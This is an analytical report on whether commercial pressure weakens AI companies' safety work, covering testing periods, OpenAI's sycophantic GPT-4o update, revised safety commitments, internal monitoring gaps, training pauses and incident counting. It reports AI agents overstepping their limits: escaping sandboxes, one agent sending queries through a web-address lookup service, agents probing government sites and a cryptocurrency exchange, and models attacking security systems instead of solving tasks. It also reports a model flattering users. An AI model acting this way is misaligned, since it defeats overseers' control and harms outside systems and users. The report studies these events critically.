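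OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. It updated its safety rules within days of the report, and the updated rules combine automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The reply is partly convincing. A team with one week instead of six months would have to work about 26 times as fast to do the same amount of testing. Automation can easily achieve that for short questions, because a company can run thousands of them at once. It helps much less with an agent that works alone for three days, because a tester who wants to study the results and try something new gets only about two rounds in a week, however many copies run at once. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

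The number of days a company spends on testing is a rough measure of care. A short testing period is not necessarily neglect, but it is if the company drops longer tests that it knows how to run. The testers' complaints suggest that OpenAI did this, but it has not published a list of what it dropped.

Companies have released models before publishing reports on their safety tests, or without publishing them at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report means outsiders can't object until customers already have the model, although it doesn't prove that the testing was late.

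Companies now have less freedom to do this. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European code. However, the California law sets no minimum testing period, so a company can comply after a week of tests.

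### Doubts about a flattering model

OpenAI has published a much fuller account of a warning it overrode. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

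The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs up, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the flattery then looks like an improvement in a trial based on their ratings. This is a common-cause failure. The testers' judgment was the only safeguard that did not depend on what users liked.

OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It could have avoided this gap, because its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged flattery and its researchers were studying related problems. Its handling of the testers' warning is a less clear case of neglect, because the warning was vague. No tester named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it does not say how often testers had doubts about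 those. If they had doubts about all of them, managers could have learned very little from this warning.

The account does not mention a deadline or a competitor. Commercial pressure may still have played a part, since a company that wants to keep its customers will tend to trust a measure of what they like, but that is different from cutting tests to beat a rival.

A flattering chatbot is far from a loss of control, and OpenAI restored the earlier version in about a day. The case matters because of how the company decided to release it. OpenAI afterwards promised to block a release over bad behaviour even if the measurements looked good, and it faced a similar choice the next year.

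### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that competition affects safety work comes from the companies' written commitments. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Under the four conditions it set, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

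These conditions rule out loosening safeguards in secret, but they still allow OpenAI to loosen them considerably. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was far below that level. OpenAI could therefore loosen a safeguard in a way that made such breaches more common and still meet the third condition. If several companies adopted similar clauses, each could lower its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful company's.

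The reasoning behind the clause also applies better to misuse than to loss of control. If criminals can already get a rival's model to write malicious software, OpenAI prevents little harm by making its own model refuse. But a rival's uncontained model does not make OpenAI's any safer. Suppose each model without proper safeguards has an independent 10% chance of escaping control, and a model with them has almost none. The chance that at least one model escapes is then about 10% if one company omits the safeguards and 19% if two do.

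Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same update, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Anthropic changed its commitments more thoroughly. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 committed it to pause the development and deployment of a model if it could not first put adequate protections in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it said was meant "to reinforce what has worked well to date", improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

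Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the strongest models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and the remaining promise to delay applies mainly if the company's leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy replaces the old promise with published risk reports, some of which outside reviewers check.

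Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the policy's achievements, such as modestly stronger safeguards and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But he objects that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and says the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

The economic models predict this kind of retreat because a company that pauses alone falls behind. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, but that would not justify weakening the safeguards on an AI model it is already building.

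A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy as often as it likes. The changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lists four revisions in the four and a half months after version 3.0. Some may be minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for dating them publicly. But an outsider checking whether the company kept a commitment must first find out which version applied at the time.

None of this proves that day-to-day safety work got worse, because a company can continue a safety practice after dropping its promise to follow it. A company can also neglect safety work without withdrawing its promises.

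### Models inside the companies

Most published safety commitments concern releasing models to customers, but the 2026 breaches all happened before a release or independently of one. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who study AI policy at GovAI. Chan said that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not name any.

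Chan and Manning do not work at an AI company, though they have written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. Their statement would be fairly weak evidence on its own, but an OpenAI document supports part of it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every training run or other internal use in which a model had tools.

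The computing power that monitoring requires may help to explain the gap. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing power of the work it monitors. That is a reason to limit monitoring when computing power is scarce, but it doesn't show why OpenAI drew the line where it did. OpenAI may have made an honest mistake about which runs were dangerous. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described research, internal use and release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

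Chan also said that companies' published tests may not represent how the companies use their models. A test of the customer version, with its filters and instructions, is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it runs without them on a research cluster. Customers can't fix this by choosing a safer product, because they never see the internal version.

### What employees say

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that researchers had struggled to contain the models in internal tests. Some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives no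 longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

This is good evidence that the worry exists at both companies, because two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. It is much weaker evidence of neglect, because the sources feared that executives would choose profits but did not describe a particular safety step that an executive had cancelled. Outsiders also can't tell how typical the sources are. Even if only 1% of a company's 3,000 employees are alarmed, a determined reporter can find 30 to interview.

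*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other in February, warning of risks. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign by leading researchers who stayed. Researchers who resign give up their jobs, which makes their warnings more believable than an anonymous remark to a reporter. But resignations have a selection effect, since researchers who are satisfied with their company's safety work don't resign over it.

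### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

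The low grades are consistent with the claim that neglect is common, but they depend on where the institute sets its standard, and a campaigning organisation may set it high. The ranking of the companies is more informative than the grades. But the ranking is also based on published policies, test results and answers to a questionnaire, so a company with good documents could rank well despite poor safety habits. The reviewers could not have known that OpenAI staff would leave a compromised test running in June 2026.

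The two top-rated companies later disclosed most of the AI break-ins of 2026. Either the ratings are a poor guide to safety, or the better companies run more dangerous tests and are more open about what goes wrong.

### OpenAI's pauses

The record also includes cases in which a company accepted a large cost for safety. In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped or delayed its own work:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
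|---|---|
| Late July | Began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | Slowed the development of Astra, its next main model |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run under new security rules |
| 25 September | Paused the training of its most advanced models again |
| 28 September | Held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The July pause followed the breach of Hugging Face. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that it was the first time the company had stopped development over safety. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra for a separate reason. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in the model. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before it continued, according to Axios'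 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company therefore took the action called for by a written commitment it had not yet weakened, while rivals were still racing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. In a test based on the July breach, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running research projects, so the delay may have contributed little.

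The second pause gives better evidence of how well the August safeguards worked. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a service that looks up web addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, took this as a sign that the safeguards were insufficient, and OpenAI agreed that the escape had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

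Although the sandbox failed in September, OpenAI says that its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a human reviewer had it three minutes later. In July, agents had been online for 12 days before the company understood what was happening. The two cases are quite different, since the September one involved a single agent that did little harm, and both figures come from OpenAI. But as the three-factor breakdown of loss of control would lead one to expect, the safety work lowered the chance that people would fail to recover in time, even though it had not blocked every way out of the sandbox.

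Three days after the second pause began, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent, and the company was not satisfied with how well it stayed within its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In 2025 the company had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, so the delay looks like the change it had promised.

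Public pressure may have done more than the promise to cause the delay. By September, OpenAI was facing questions from governments whose websites its agents had probed, and the delay came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. An organization that has just had a very public accident will be careful for a while, as BP and NASA were.

The pauses also cost OpenAI no current sales, because ChatGPT and its other products kept running, though the company lost time against its competitors. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the September decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process".

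Anthropic was slower to pause training. In August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September it had also paused some advanced training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, which is a fairly convincing sign of effort because it has an immediate commercial cost.

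### How much commercial pressure explains

The revised commitments are the best evidence that rivals influence safety decisions, since both companies mention rivals in writing. Competitive pressure is a weaker explanation for the events of June and July 2026, when OpenAI's staff misread the agents' behaviour, and for GPT-4o's flattery, a case in which the company trusted the wrong measurement. Hurry may have contributed to both, but neither account describes a manager refusing to fund a precaution or moving a deadline forward.

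The pauses count against the simplest version of the race model, in which companies cut safety work however great the danger. They fit versions in which a company holds back once the danger to itself is large enough. After July, another breach could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led to lawsuits and new regulation, so caution was also in its commercial interest. The company may be less cautious about a danger it has not yet experienced.

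Researchers could test the effect of pressure more directly by comparing how long each model was tested with how soon a rival was expected to release its own model, much as Carpenter's team did with drug approvals and deadlines. For this, companies would have to publish the start and end dates of every testing period, including those for models they never released.

The stock market may provide another comparison. Anthropic has gone public, while OpenAI put off its listing in September, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported. In other industries, firms that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries. If the same pressure affects AI companies, Anthropic's safety work should suffer in quarters when its profits are close to forecast. Two companies are far too few for a proper study, but an evaluator with access to both could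 still check for this pattern.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have started letting outsiders check their work from the inside. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's agents, now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

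OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involved METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, under rules that cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The evaluators decide what to publish, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is a clear improvement on the six-day investigation after the July breach, whose scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. An evaluator on site can also see whether staff carry out a safety step, which Ontario's hospital records could not show for surgical checklists. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators are there because the company invited them. An evaluator who hopes to stay has a reason to soften criticism, and one who works within a fixed scope may never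 see an important problem outside it. The arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce incidents.

### Why incident counts mislead

No public data set links AI companies' safety practices to their rates of incidents. Existing records mostly repeat news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects AI incidents from press articles and uses software to summarise them. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes breaches at two other companies but states that "no agents left OpenAI's network". The quoted statement may mean that no agent copied itself elsewhere, but a researcher who relied on the entry could easily record the incident as contained.

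Even an accurate list would be misleading, because a company can report only what it finds:

reported incidents = runs × incident rate × share found and disclosed

Two invented companies illustrate the problem:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 1 | 5 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 50 |
| Share found and disclosed | 90% | 10% |
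| Reported incidents | 9 | 5 |

The careless company has five times as many incidents, but it reports only about half as many.

How many incidents a company discloses depends partly on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic reported its break-ins only after it had searched its old test runs, and a wider search turned up another. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents since July, as Kahn reports, because it went looking for them. A company that never searched would have reported fewer incidents than either. For the same reason, a company's count of recorded incidents can rise just after it improves its monitoring, even if its models are behaving better.

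Outsiders have found some activity that the companies had not reported. Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. It also reported an unsuccessful attempt on a US Department of Education website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. The company had not confirmed this when Condon (2026) described it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. When an outside search overlaps with the company's own, it can add cases and also allow an estimate of how many incidents both missed, using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake.

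Suppose a company finds 40 incidents in its logs, and an outside team searching the same logs finds 20, of which 10 are on the company's list. The company then seems to catch about half of what is there, so the true total is about

40 × 20 / 10 = 80

Together the two teams have found 50 incidents, which leaves about 30 that neither has seen. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams use similar AI models to read the logs, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than estimated. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could make this calculation if the companies gave them the full logs and let them search before seeing the companies' own lists. To calculate a rate that anyone could compare, they would also need to publish the number of runs, how long the agents worked, what access the agents had and which safeguards were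 on.
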